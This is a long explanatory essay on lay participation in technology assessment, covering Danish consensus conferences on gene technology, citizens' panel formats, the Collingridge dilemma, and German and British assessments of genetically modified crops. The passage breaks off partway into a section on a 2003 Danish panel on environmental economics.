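# Lay deliberation about unfamiliar technologies: consensus conferences, citizens' panels and technology assessment

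## What technology assessment is and why lay people were brought into it

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, made to inform public decisions. Since the 1970s parliaments have mostly left the work to experts, who write reports for legislators. In 1987, however, the Danish Board of Technology, a public body then one year old, recruited a small group of people with no professional stake in gene technology. It gave this lay panel time to study the subject and question specialists, then asked for its verdict. Governments, research councils and universities in many countries have since convened lay panels on genetically modified food, nanotechnology, plans to cool the climate, human genome editing and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Assessment in which citizens or interest groups do part of the judging, alongside experts, is called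 participatory technology assessment.

### Assessment by experts

Early arguments for technology assessment concerned the balance of power in Washington more than the public. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress, which had no independent scientific advice. The remark appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of the agency that Congress later created.

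Representative Emilio Daddario, whose House subcommittee did much of the early thinking on technology assessment, defined it in 1967 as policy research that gives a policymaker a balanced appraisal. The assessor looks for desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences, starting with a technology's direct effects and then considering what those effects cause. Daddario called the result an aid to judgment, not a substitute for it. He chose "present human values and political motivations" as the standard for assessment because he reasoned that changes in people's values come slowly and are hard to predict. That rule is reasonable for a ten-year study of pesticide run-off, but much less so for a technology that may change what people want.

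Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Over two decades its staff produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and a report generally took 18 months or longer. In 1995, during a drive to shrink the government, Congress stopped funding it. Critics mainly charged that the office duplicated the work of other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, some also complained that the public had too few ways to contribute and that the office was inconsistent in spotting ethical and social implications. Advocates of lay panels were making much the same criticisms of expert assessment in general.

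Europe had copied the American model by then. *Cross-European Technology Assessment* recounts how the parliamentary offices of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and the European Parliament formed a network in 1990, called European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA). EPTA now has 23 members, which draw on both experts and citizen panels. Political support has been fragile even for the pioneers. In 2012 the Danish parliament repealed the act that established its Board of Technology, and the Board continues as a private foundation, renamed Democracy X in 2024, according to EPTA's *Denmark*.

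EPTA's *What is Technology Assessment?* divides the work into a cognitive part (gathering the relevant knowledge), a normative part (dialogue that helps people form opinions) and a pragmatic part (processes that help decisions get made). Expert reports do the cognitive part well, and the case for involving lay people rests mostly on the normative part.

### Values and trust

Advocates gave two reasons for adding citizens, and the first was that choices about technology involve values. In *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021), who between them have organised panels across the United States, point out that years of research have not settled the disputes over genetically modified organisms or nuclear waste. Where the facts are uncertain, each side can find studies to cite, and they still disagree about aims. In a cost-benefit analysis, somebody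 has to put a value on a human life and decide which risks are worth which benefits and whose life the technology may disrupt. Training in toxicology or engineering does not answer these questions. An analyst who answers them anyway is making a political choice and presenting it as part of the method.

In 2000 the science committee of Britain's House of Lords similarly concluded that policymakers were treating some questions as scientific when they were only partly so. The committee wrote that leaving out moral and social concerns "invites hostility", as quoted in edie's *House of Lords committee says scientists need to rebuild public's trust*.

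One objection to lay panels is that democracies already elect representatives to weigh values. The argument from values shows that experts have no special authority over such questions, but not that fifteen lay people have any. Levidow (2009), in *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology?*, quotes the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling's reply that a panel is most useful when it opens up the range of possible decisions and elected bodies then choose among them publicly. Most sponsors, the bodies that pay for or commission panels, treat the results as advice.

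The other reason was that public trust in experts had weakened. Presenting the Lords inquiry in June 2000, Lord Jenkin traced this to a run of British controversies over genetically modified organisms, the cattle disease BSE, and Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil-storage buoy, in the Atlantic (Foundation for Science and Technology, 2000). BSE had turned out to threaten people after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The committee identified a "crisis of trust" and asked researchers to embrace "a new mood for dialogue" (Research Professional News, *Twenty years after influential Lords report*).

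The evidence for a general crisis was weaker than the phrase suggested. Jenkin remarked on the paradox that people were fascinated by science while distrusting scientists. A few years later the think tank Demos, which had championed public engagement, cited a British poll in which 86 per cent of people thought that science makes a good contribution to society, a figure that had risen. Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a blog post on the Demos pamphlet, noted no sign of growing distrust. These findings are consistent if people generally like science but doubt the officials who tell them that a particular product is safe. In that case a panel can help only if it changes how officials decide.

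The two reasons also imply different measures of success. A panel meant to bring in values succeeds when it judges well and somebody uses the judgment, while one meant to build trust succeeds when the public calms down, whatever the panel concluded. Lars Klüver, a long-time advocate at the Danish Board of Technology whom Levidow cites, thought that the wish to manage conflict had come to drive official interest in participation, whereas the original hope had been to let citizens challenge policy. A closely related charge is that organisers engineer consent by designing a panel to make people accept a decision already taken.

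### The formats compared

In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė compared twelve models for involving citizens, using 289 cases. The comparison was for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. The figures below are its averages, with ranges where the spread is wide. Public dialogue, in which workshops explore how people reason about a technology, most closely matches the model called "citizens' dialogue".

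| Format | Size | Length | Selection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days over 2 weeks | Random, balanced by demographic group | Joint report that aims at consensus |
| Citizens' jury | 34 (12 to 24 in the original American design) | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Random, often by a two-stage lottery | Joint recommendations, often by vote |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 (36 to 161) | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | By lot, balanced by demographic group | Detailed recommendations by majority vote, often with a minority report |
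| Deliberative poll | 226 (62 to 669) | 1.6 days | Random sample | Survey results before and after; no joint verdict |
| Public dialogue | 148 (18 to 499) | 2.1 days over 4 weeks | Random in the cases counted | Broad ideas, usually in a researcher's report |

In a two-stage lottery, the organisers post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to a random part of the population and then draw a balanced group from the people who accept, so even a careful lottery selects only from people willing to take part. The selection column describes the stricter panels, because Česnulaitytė counted only randomly selected panels that a public authority had commissioned and that met face to face for at least a day. Nineteen consensus conferences qualified, though organisers around the world have held more than fifty. The original Danish format also runs longer than the average, with two preparatory weekends before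 the conference. Organisers use the names loosely, and the OECD reclassified several British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because of their size and length.

The output column matters most for assessing a panel's judgment. A deliberative poll produces statistics from a couple of hundred people that can be compared with other data, but the questionnaire may record little about why anyone changed their mind. A consensus conference produces reasons in the panelists' own words, though they come from sixteen people under pressure to agree on a text. In a public dialogue, the reasons usually reach the reader through a researcher who has chosen which remarks to report.

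### The Collingridge dilemma and upstream engagement

Whichever format the sponsor picks, there may be no good time to hold the panel. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology early in its life, but cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote the end of the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

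Controlling a technology late is difficult partly for political reasons. Effective intervention requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Political support in particular is harder to find once companies have built factories and customers rely on the product.

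Genetically modified crops illustrate both halves of the dilemma. According to *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999), scientists produced the first genetically modified plant in 1983, and farmers first grew such crops on a large scale in 1996. When the Danish panel met in 1987, some choices were still open, but there were no commercial harvests to learn from. Ten more countries held their first consensus conferences between 1996 and 1999. Six of them chose modified food or crops as the subject, when modified soya and maize from the United States were reaching the world market. Those six panels had more evidence but less to decide, since companies had made the main technical and commercial choices years before.

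Collingridge's remedies were mostly meant to keep decisions correctable. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate error, and making experts less dogmatic. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies. They add that people facing a new technology may have learned something useful from earlier decisions of the same kind, even when they know little about the technology itself.

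The response that caught on in Britain was upstream engagement, which means involving the public at the research stage, before products exist. Wilsdon and Willis (2004) made the case for it in a pamphlet for Demos, arguing that debates about risk are important but that people also want to know who owns a technology, who benefits from it and what purposes it will serve. These questions can be discussed early, since a citizen can have a sound opinion about who should own a crop patent without knowing what the crop will do to field margins. *Moving engagement upstream*, a 2007 article on nanotechnology, describes late engagement as liable to be a token exercise, whatever the organisers intend, once commercial commitments have settled the important decisions.

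In 2005, Wilsdon and colleagues were already observing, in a passage Levidow quotes, that some people presented public engagement as a way to manage a technology's impacts and prevent controversy, although the aim had been to help shape its direction. Critics cited by Genus and Stirling found that the key commitments were often made elsewhere, at an earlier stage than the one citizens were involved in.

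Holding a panel earlier in a technology's development gives it more influence but less information, a deeper problem that better organisation would not solve. The panel can still discuss ownership and purpose, but if its subject is cooling the climate or making heritable changes to human genes, it also has to form some view of what life would be like afterwards. Jurors in a criminal trial judge something that has already happened, and patients considering an operation can usually talk to people who have had it. Members of an early panel can do neither, and nor can the experts who brief them, whose knowledge of how the technology works does not tell them what living with it would be like.

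### Five tests of a lay judgment

The usual evaluations of panels hardly address whether people can judge outcomes that nobody has lived through. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in another chapter of the OECD study, assess panels by the fairness of the design, the quality of the deliberation, the influence on policy and the effect on the wider public. The most common method of evaluation, used in 67 per cent of cases, was an anonymous survey of the participants; 17 per cent had an academic analysis. Participants can report whether they felt heard, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their conclusions were right.

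A panel should produce a considered judgment, which is an opinion that people form after learning the relevant facts, hearing opposing arguments and weighing them against their values. Five tests help determine whether it has done so.

1. Factual understanding. Panelists should know what the technology does, what the experts dispute and what nobody knows yet. A researcher can check this with a quiz, or by having specialists read the panel's report for errors.
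2. Reasons given. The verdict should rest on reasons that actually support it, and the panel should have an answer to the best argument on the other side. Well-informed people can fail this test by reciting facts and then voting on instinct.
3. Stability against changes in briefing. Panelists learn about the technology from briefing material: documents, talks and films that somebody else has chosen. A new and relevant fact ought to move them. A different speaker with the same facts, or a different framing (the choice of question, terms and comparisons), ought not to move them much.
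4. Agreement between panels. Separate groups that study the same question should reach similar conclusions, or differ for reasons that an observer can identify, such as a difference in national values.
5. Endorsement by the people who later live with the outcome. If a panel approved a technology, those people should be glad that it did, and if the panel imposed conditions, they should find that the conditions were the right ones.

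Passing one test does little to guarantee passing the others. Two panels may agree because they watched the same misleading film. A panel may get every fact right and still reverse its verdict when the organisers replace one witness.

Later endorsement comes closest to answering the question, but it is by far the hardest to observe. The wait may last decades, and few sponsors fund a follow-up. The evidence is also lopsided, because when a panel's refusal keeps a technology out, nobody lives with it, and the people who went without cannot say what they missed. Even when the technology is adopted, much else changes at the same time. Daddario noted in 1967 that the further ahead an assessor looks, the more causes each effect has.

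Daddario proposed to measure a technology's consequences against present values, but people who grow up with the technology will judge it by values that it may have helped to form. If they approve of it, the panel may have foreseen their interests correctly, or they may have adapted to something their grandparents had good reason to refuse, and surveying them would not show which. The nearest substitute available at the time of decision is to consult people who already live with something related, such as a hereditary disease that gene editing might prevent. They know the problem from experience, though they have not lived with the remedy either.

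## Denmark, 1987 to 1999: the first consensus conferences on gene technology

The Danish Board of Technology adapted the consensus conference from an American model. From 1977, panels of experts in the United States had assessed medical technologies at "consensus development conferences" (Hendriks, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, 2005). The Board kept the joint verdict but had lay people reach it, with experts serving as witnesses. According to the Board's own list, reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, it held 22 such conferences between 1987 and 2002, on subjects ranging from food irradiation to road pricing. Seven dealt with genes or human reproduction, including the 1999 conference on genetically modified food.

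### The procedure

The Board looked for a subject that parliament was about to take up and that was moderate in scope, wider than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. These details come from the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, which argues for bringing such methods to the United States. A steering committee oversaw the preparations and screened the background paper before the panel saw it. Its members might include a university scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and the Board's project manager.

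To find panelists, the Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of one or two thousand adults. Anyone interested sent in a one-page letter about their background and their reasons for taking part. The Board usually received 100 to 200 replies and picked about 15 people who differed in age, occupation, education and region, none with special knowledge of the subject. Panels included office workers, homemakers and garbage collectors, but because all of them had chosen to apply in writing, they were not typical of people in their occupations.

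At the first preparatory weekend, the panelists discussed the background paper, which laid out the political positions on the subject, and began to write questions with the help of a neutral facilitator. The Board used these questions to look for experts, who might be scientists, ethicists, social scientists, or people from unions, industry and environmental groups. At the second weekend, the panelists read more, refined their questions and helped choose which experts to invite. The experts then prepared spoken and written answers in plain language.

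The best feature of the design was that a Danish panel decided what it wanted to know before most of the experts had been picked. At an ordinary hearing, the organisers choose the witnesses, who largely choose what to talk about. Choosing the questions first weakened the organisers' control over how the issue was framed but did not remove it, because the panelists wrote their questions after reading a paper that somebody else had commissioned.

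The public conference lasted three days according to the Board and four according to the Wilson Center. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts spoke for 20 to 30 minutes each and took questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examined them, and the audience could join in. The experts then withdrew, and the panel began to write. It finished a first draft late in the evening, and small groups then reworked its parts. In the four-day version, the writing also filled the third day. On the last day, the panelists presented their document to the experts, the public and the press, usually in the parliament building. The experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the panel's opinions. The Board then sent the document, with the experts' papers, to members of parliament.

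*The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation from 2026, stresses that panelists were supposed to reach agreement through discussion, without a majority vote or bargaining. They looked for wording they could all accept and recorded any remaining disagreement in the document. Because they did not vote, a reader may not learn whether one person dissented or six. When panelists agreed late in the evening, after two days of testimony, they may have persuaded each other, or they may have been tired and settled for a vague sentence.

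The Board's claim to hear the public through fifteen people assumed that panelists would keep their basic values even as they learned facts and perhaps changed their opinions. An Open University course text takes this view from Lars Klüver of the Board and calls it a presumption, adding that opinions are hard to tell apart from values and that changes in values are hard to measure. Klüver's own chapter, *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998), cites a working paper that Rienecker and Erichsen wrote for the Board in 1990, a psychological survey of how one lay panel developed during a conference. If values do shift over two weekends and a conference, the panel's conclusions reflect an unusual experience that its neighbours have not had, rather than what those neighbours would think if they knew more.

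### Gene technology in industry and agriculture, 1987

Danes had been arguing about gene technology for several years before the first panel met. Environmental groups started the debate in the mid-1980s, and the Danish branch of Friends of the Earth published booklets calling for a law on the release of genetically modified organisms. In 1986 a "green" majority in parliament passed the Gene Technology Act, which prohibited releasing a modified organism without sufficient knowledge of the ecological consequences. Levidow explains that this requirement amounted to a ban for several years, and Jesper Toft (1996), who had been closely involved in Friends of the Earth Denmark, calls it a virtual ban. Parliament also paid for a public information campaign and set aside part of the money for environmental groups and trade unions.

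The Board timed its conference, "Gene Technology in Industry and Agriculture", to coincide with parliament's debate on the subject. The panel discussed ethical questions as well as risks. Parliament accepted one of the panel's main recommendations and voted to exclude animals from the national research and development programme on gene technology for 1987 to 1990.

Few lay panels anywhere can point to so direct a result, but it is hard to say how much the panel contributed to it. Parliament had all but banned releases a year earlier, so it probably needed little persuading to leave animals out of a research budget. Levidow and the Wilson Center both credit the conference, but neither offers evidence of how members would have voted without it. The decision also kept public money away from animal research only for the life of one programme, after which parliament could reconsider. Collingridge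 would have approved, since a mistake would have been fairly easy to correct. But like other refusals, the vote cannot be tested by whether people later endorse it.

The local meetings that followed reached far more people than the conference. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 of these meetings across the country, covering both human and non-human uses of biotechnology. Organisers often invited environmental groups to speak because they were the most visible critics. The government later paid for another programme, run by trade unions, with teaching materials on whether modified crops would ease or worsen the problems of growing a single crop over large areas.

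Levidow thinks the conference had its deeper effect through this wider debate. Danish regulators came under pressure to consider how modified crops would affect herbicide use and farming as a whole, and parliament's environment committee questioned them, often with questions campaigners had supplied. Denmark then pressed for the same approach in Europe, where governments accepted it in the late 1990s. The account is plausible, but under it the lay panel deserves only part of the credit. Friends of the Earth had its own public funding and ran ten conferences on related subjects. According to Toft, Denmark relaxed its near-ban in 1991 in response to a European directive.

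The Wilson Center also cites a 1991 European Commission study that found Danes understood and supported their national biotechnology policy more than other Europeans did theirs. Advocates like this finding, but Danish policy was both debated and strict, and either could explain the support.

The 1992 conference on genetically engineered animals is better evidence of how lay people reason. The panelists worried that patents on animals would encourage people to treat them purely as objects, and that human beings might later be treated the same way. They thought modified animals released into the wild might displace wild species or pass on unwanted traits, but saw little danger in modified cows behind a fence. They also supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. People who merely disliked the technology would not have drawn these distinctions. Klüver thought that lay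 people did "as fine a job as an ethicist could". He was not a neutral judge, since his own organisation ran the conferences, and an ethicist would have had to say more about how a patent on a pig leads to treating people as objects. Still, the panel did well at giving reasons that fit its conclusions.

### Gene therapy, 1995

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into the cells of a living patient. Doctors first tried it on people in 1990, and the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) reports more than 100 trials for 1995. The conference took place in a Copenhagen theatre from 22 to 25 September 1995. The panel had 11 members, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation.

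The Board wanted a lay evaluation of the technology's prospects, including whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. In its introduction to the conference report, the Board raised questions about safety, cost, priorities and whether changes could pass to later generations. It also asked how people would see themselves and their illnesses as more "adjustments" were made to the body. Laboratory work could help with the question of inheritance, but nobody at the conference, expert or lay, could answer the question about self-perception from experience.

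Patents were one of two matters on which the panelists had to trust what they heard. The experts, referring to Danish practice, told them that medical treatments could not be patented. This was correct but incomplete. European patent law excludes methods of treating the human body, but not the products doctors use in the treatment, and in gene therapy the product may contain a patented gene. A 1998 European Union directive on biotechnology patents, which Denmark made law in 2000, confirmed that genes can be patented. The Danish Board of Technology's *Patent på mennesker* (2003) explained this to members of parliament and added that critics thought the directive was imprecise and could allow patents that were far too broad.

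The experts were therefore right that methods of treatment cannot be patented, but a lay person who heard this might well conclude, wrongly, that no company could control access to gene therapy or charge a monopoly price for it. The panel's procedure was badly suited to catching this kind of error. Experts could correct factual mistakes in the final document, but a panel that repeated the experts' own misleading statement would have made no factual mistake.

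The other matter was how fast the technology would develop. Meyer recalls that optimists promised treatments for a range of cancers and for single-gene disorders (*Science in public*, a plan for a study of the Danish, German and British debates of 1992 to 1995). Pessimists feared that doctors would treat normal traits as diseases or make changes that children would inherit. Both sides commonly gave a timescale of 15 to 20 years. Meyer found, towards the end of that period, that events had fallen short of these visions. European regulators did not license a gene therapy until 2012.

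Cross-examination is much better at exposing disagreements between experts than assumptions they all share. In 1995, both the enthusiasts and the alarmists wrongly assumed that the technology would soon work. A lay panel asked about the future will tend to adopt such errors, however carefully it weighs the rest of the evidence.

### Influence on parliament

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, tried to measure what the conferences had achieved. He surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length and added a representative poll of the public. According to the Wilson Center, about 35 per cent of Danes knew about consensus conferences by 1995, a high figure for a procedure that involves some fifteen citizens at a time. The politicians Joss interviewed generally liked the conferences, and several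 took down reports they kept on their office shelves.

Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology* gives less flattering figures from a survey of members of parliament. They come from an unnamed European study, very probably Joss's. Three quarters of the members knew about consensus conferences, and about half of these had attended one. Only 13 per cent of those who knew about the conferences, or about one member in ten overall, thought that they sometimes led to initiatives, debates or even discussions in parliament. Joss concluded that participation should be understood as a "facilitating mechanism" and not as a substitute for the usual political process.

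Supporters usually point to three decisions by parliament: the vote on animal research, a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices, and restrictions on genetic testing by employers and insurers. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, found it very hard to identify recommendations that had passed directly into public policy, though they accept that the Board had a wider influence. Timing helps to explain the difference. The Wilson Center traces all three decisions to conferences held in the late 1980s, the first four of the 22. Parliament was writing its early rules on biotechnology in those years. According to Heierbacher, later reports often arrived years before parliament took up a subject, or a few months after it had decided.

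The conferences also had influence outside parliament. In the early 1990s the Danish biotechnology company Novo Nordisk reviewed its research strategy after a conference report. The panelists had deplored the idea of designing animals to withstand industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. A company can use a lay panel to learn early what customers will refuse, and can act on the findings without waiting for parliament to take up the issue.

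### Danish institutions and the fate of the Board

Foreign visitors have often attributed Denmark's record to its political culture. The House of Lords committee that diagnosed a crisis of trust in Britain visited Denmark and described a country that prefers consensus to confrontation. Horst and Irwin trace this culture to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who inspired the folk high schools, where ordinary Danes were to learn through discussion and become a self-governing people. Grundtvig thought that farmers understood practical life better than university scholars did. In this tradition, a lay person can speak for the whole community, while an expert speaks for a specialism. Horst and Irwin warn other countries against importing the conference without the political culture around it.

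The warning is fair, but the claim that Danish success depends on Danish institutions covers both how well panels judge and how much politicians listen. There is little reason to think that the quality of a panel's judgment depends on Danish institutions. Time, a briefing that opposing interests had checked, and the right to set their own questions seem to have helped the panelists, and organisers elsewhere can provide all three. The format had come from the United States, and it soon spread beyond Denmark. Health Canada counted about 30 such panels in a dozen countries by mid-1999, 18 of them run by the Danish Board. This shows that other countries can adopt the format, but not that it works equally well everywhere. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, a comparison of two conferences held in 1998, found that their democratic content depended heavily on how the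 organisers had framed the issue at the start.

The conferences' political influence depended on local conditions more specific than a national preference for consensus. In 1987 Denmark had a green majority in parliament, a year-old law on gene technology, public money for hundreds of meetings and an adult education network able to host them. Fifteen years later the conferences had lost much of their influence, although the folk high schools and the memory of Grundtvig remained. The national culture had not changed enough in that time to explain the decline by itself.

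This culture of popular debate could also be used against the Board. In his 2002 New Year speech, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" that threatened free popular debate. Three weeks later his right-wing government included the Board of Technology in a list of expert bodies to close, although the Board had spent fifteen years giving lay people the chance to question experts. The Board survived with less money. It held a consensus conference in 2005 as part of an externally funded European project, and had no plans for another when Horst and Irwin wrote.

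The next attempt to close the Board, this time by a centre-left government, succeeded. When the plan appeared in the budget negotiations for 2012, the heads of Europe's other parliamentary technology assessment offices protested in an open letter to the Danish parliament. EPTA (2011) credited the Board with a leading role in the field. On 1 February 2012 the minister for research, Morten Østergaard, introduced the bill to repeal the law on the Board (Folketinget, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012). A private foundation took over the Board's name and work on 20 June. It expected a turnover of about nine million kroner, or 1.2 million euros, a year (EPTA, *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*). Ten years earlier the Board had received a public subsidy of about 13 million kroner.

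Parliament kept some ties to the foundation. A committee arranged a temporary framework for cooperation in 2012 and 2013, and two members, one from the nationalist right and one from the far left, joined the foundation's provisional council. A later report by Folketinget shows that the committee also wanted the foundation to stay in the European network.

The foundation has done well as a business. In 2023 it merged with DeltagerDanmark, which worked with Danish municipalities on climate and energy, to form Democracy X. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* put the combined staff at 65, compared with about 12 at the old Board's secretariat. Democracy X is non-profit, but its services "must be financed", according to its Civic Tech Field Guide entry, *DEMOCRACY X*. It generally has to find somebody willing to pay before it can take up a subject, whereas the old Board could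 spend its annual grant on a subject that no client had asked about.

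## Germany 1991–92, Britain 1994 and Denmark 2003: expert facts and citizens' values

The Danish rule that experts could correct a panel's facts but not its opinions rests on a theory about who knows what. Most organisers of lay panels rely on the same theory, usually without spelling it out. It has four premises:

1. Questions about a technology are either empirical (what will happen?) or normative (what should people do about it?).
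2. Researchers can answer the empirical questions without taking sides on the normative ones, and should answer them first.
3. Experts have more authority than other people on empirical questions.
4. Experts have no more authority than other citizens on normative questions.

If all this is right, experts should establish the facts and citizens should then decide what to make of them. The last two premises are hard to dispute. The argument is weakest where it assumes that researchers can finish the empirical work before anyone takes a position on values. Somebody first has to decide which questions to ask, what to compare the technology with and how much evidence is enough. If those decisions express values, citizens who join after the experts have finished are too late to influence them.

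### Herbicide-resistant crops in Germany

The most explicit attempt to separate facts from values was an assessment of crops genetically engineered to resist herbicides, which the Social Science Research Center Berlin ran from February 1991 to June 1993. Farmers can spray such a crop with a nonselective herbicide, which kills almost every other plant in the field. The federal research ministry paid for the assessment. It had no lay panel, and the 50 to 60 participants came from industry, environmental groups, regulatory agencies and science. In *Transgenic Herbicide-Resistant Crops* (1997), the organisers, van den Daele, Pühler and Sukopp, call empirical questions "a proper domain of experts" and assign normative ones to "lay persons as citizens".

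The method worked well on a narrow question. The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute in Freiburg, claimed that inserting a gene disturbs a plant's other genes in a way that natural processes do not. Geneticists answered that plants contain transposons, stretches of DNA that jump around by themselves and cause similar disturbances. The organisers set out the exchange in 32 numbered steps. Critics objected that transposons jump only to particular sites and that the jumps are reversible. The geneticists replied that the scientists behind the hypothesis about particular sites had withdrawn it, and that a departing transposon often leaves a mutation behind, which makes side effects more likely. By the final conference even the critics accepted the comparison, "as far as we know today". According to van den Daele and colleagues, the Öko-Institut kept making its original claim outside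 the assessment.

The environmental groups had wanted from the start to begin with the problem of weeds and compare ways of controlling them, including organic farming. The organisers instead began with the technology and asked about its consequences. They argued that the wider comparison would at least double the work, but as a concession they commissioned one report on weed control in organic farming. They also tried unsuccessfully to recruit farmers.

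When the final conference opened in June 1993, the environmental groups walked out. They complained that unpaid participation took too much time, that the organisers had too much influence over the summary, and that participating companies and scientists had applied to release herbicide-resistant plants without telling the others. Gill (1993), a critic who had spoken at the first conference for a campaign group that soon left, describes the draft results in *Partizipative Technikfolgenabschätzung* as a stack of paper about 20 centimetres high, some of which arrived at the last minute. The remaining groups offered to stay if they could have about a fifth of the final report for a dissenting opinion and 50,000 marks to prepare it, but the organisers had no money left.

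Van den Daele and colleagues rightly argue that nobody can legitimately leave a fair procedure just because the results are unwelcome. But the groups had objected to the question at the first conference, before there were any results, although they then went along with the programme. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, calls the groups' position a "participation trap". They could either argue about risks within the official framework and so help to legitimise it, or leave and lose their say.

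### How comparisons and burdens of proof express values

Participants expected nonselective herbicides to reduce the amount that farmers spray by 10 to 20 per cent. This is an improvement on existing intensive farming, but close to nothing if the goal is no herbicide in the groundwater. Field trials can measure the reduction, but they cannot show which comparison is right. Using current farming as the baseline treats it as an acceptable place to start, even though the choice looks technical because every study needs a baseline and data on current farming are easy to find.

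Van den Daele and colleagues concede that the choice of a frame of reference "is itself a matter of evaluation". They also found some critics using two baselines at once. These critics would have counted a 10 per cent increase in herbicides as harm, but would not have counted a 10 per cent cut as an improvement.

Gill explains that leaving alternatives out of an assessment weakens critics' arguments. Someone who says that 8,000 road deaths a year are simply too many can be accused of picking an arbitrary limit. Their case is much stronger if public transport could provide the same mobility with far fewer deaths. By confining the assessment to one technology, the organisers deprived the technology's opponents of this kind of argument, even if they only meant to keep the work manageable.

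The burden of proof raises a similar difficulty. Under German law, critics had to show a relevant risk before the state could ban the crops, but the companies did not have to show a benefit to avoid a ban. The side that has to prove its case loses when there is no evidence either way. This happened with one important question, because participants could not establish whether engineered plants would have more or fewer unexpected changes in their metabolism than conventionally bred plants.

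Let *p* be the probability that a crop is dangerous, *H* the harm from approving a dangerous crop, and *L* the loss from refusing a safe one. Refusal is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *H*). If both mistakes are equally bad, regulators should refuse the crop only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If approving a dangerous crop is nine times as bad, they should refuse it at any probability above 10 per cent. Experts can try to estimate *p*, but how bad one mistake is compared with the other depends on people's values. Anyone who decides how much proof to demand, and from whom, is therefore also making a value judgement about the two mistakes.

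Van den Daele and colleagues acknowledge that the legal rule rests on a value judgment, that the freedom to innovate justifies accepting unforeseen harm. They have a good argument against reversing the rule completely. Nobody can prove that a technology has no hidden risks, so a strict reversal would block every innovation, and would rule out old technologies too if regulators applied it consistently. But many intermediate rules are possible. Most participants favoured some extra safety measures for a limited period, followed by a review, and lay people could have debated how long and how strict those measures should be. The organisers admit that their early decisions about the programme contributed to the neglect of normative questions.

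### Plant biotechnology in Britain

Britain's first national consensus conference took place at Regent's College, London, in November 1994. The Science Museum ran it, funded by the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council. According to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*, the 16 panelists included an A-level student, a retired engineer, an airline pilot and a road sweeper. The Independent reported that the organisers had picked them at random from 400 people who answered advertisements. Times Higher Education reported that the panelists chose seven key questions over two weekends, then debated them with experts for three days in front of the public and the press.

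They planned to ask, among other things, why anybody needed the new technology. The German environmental groups had wanted to start with much the same question, and here people with no stake in the dispute thought it an obvious one to ask.

The panel's report came close to a conditional approval of plant biotechnology. The panelists wanted compulsory labels on genetically modified food so that shoppers could choose, and they opposed any extension of patent rights, contrary to government policy. They thought British regulation was among the strictest in the world but could still improve, and that society would have to adapt its economic and social structures to use biotechnology well. The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". A campaign group, the Genetics Forum, published extracts from the report under the title "Whose consensus?" to show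 how far the panel disagreed with the government.

Purdue, a critic whom Levidow quotes at length, argued that the format had reinforced the division between expert and lay knowledge. Because lay people asked the questions and experts answered them, the panelists had to exaggerate their ignorance, and they deferred to experts even on subjects outside the experts' fields. In the public sessions, the chairman tended to let supporters of biotechnology speak as authorities on almost anything, while campaigners had to prove their expertise. The organisers also told the panel to write a single report without minority views. Panelists had worried among themselves about who controlled the direction of research, but in the report this concern was mostly reduced to recommendations on safety and patents.

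Purdue's criticism of how the organisers and the chairman treated people is persuasive, though one conference cannot show what the same 16 panelists would have concluded under other arrangements. They did not always defer to officials and rejected official policy on patents, but a lay person can take a view on patents and labels without knowing much biology. According to Levidow, panelists often doubted that official experts were neutral, yet their report largely did not challenge the prevailing definitions of risk and benefit. The format seems to have let them disagree about policy while discouraging them from questioning the assumptions behind the expert advice.

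### Environmental economics in Denmark

In May 2003 the Danish Board of Technology gave a lay panel the unusual task of judging a form of expertise, environmental economics. Environmental economists put money values on things such as clean water and biodiversity so that governments can weigh a policy's costs against its benefits. Denmark's right-of-centre government had taken up the approach under the slogan "more environment for money" and had created an institute to apply it, led by the controversial statistician Bjørn Lomborg. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, followed the four-day conference. Nine of the 19 experts who appeared were economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist and representatives of a conservation group and the country's Ethical Council.

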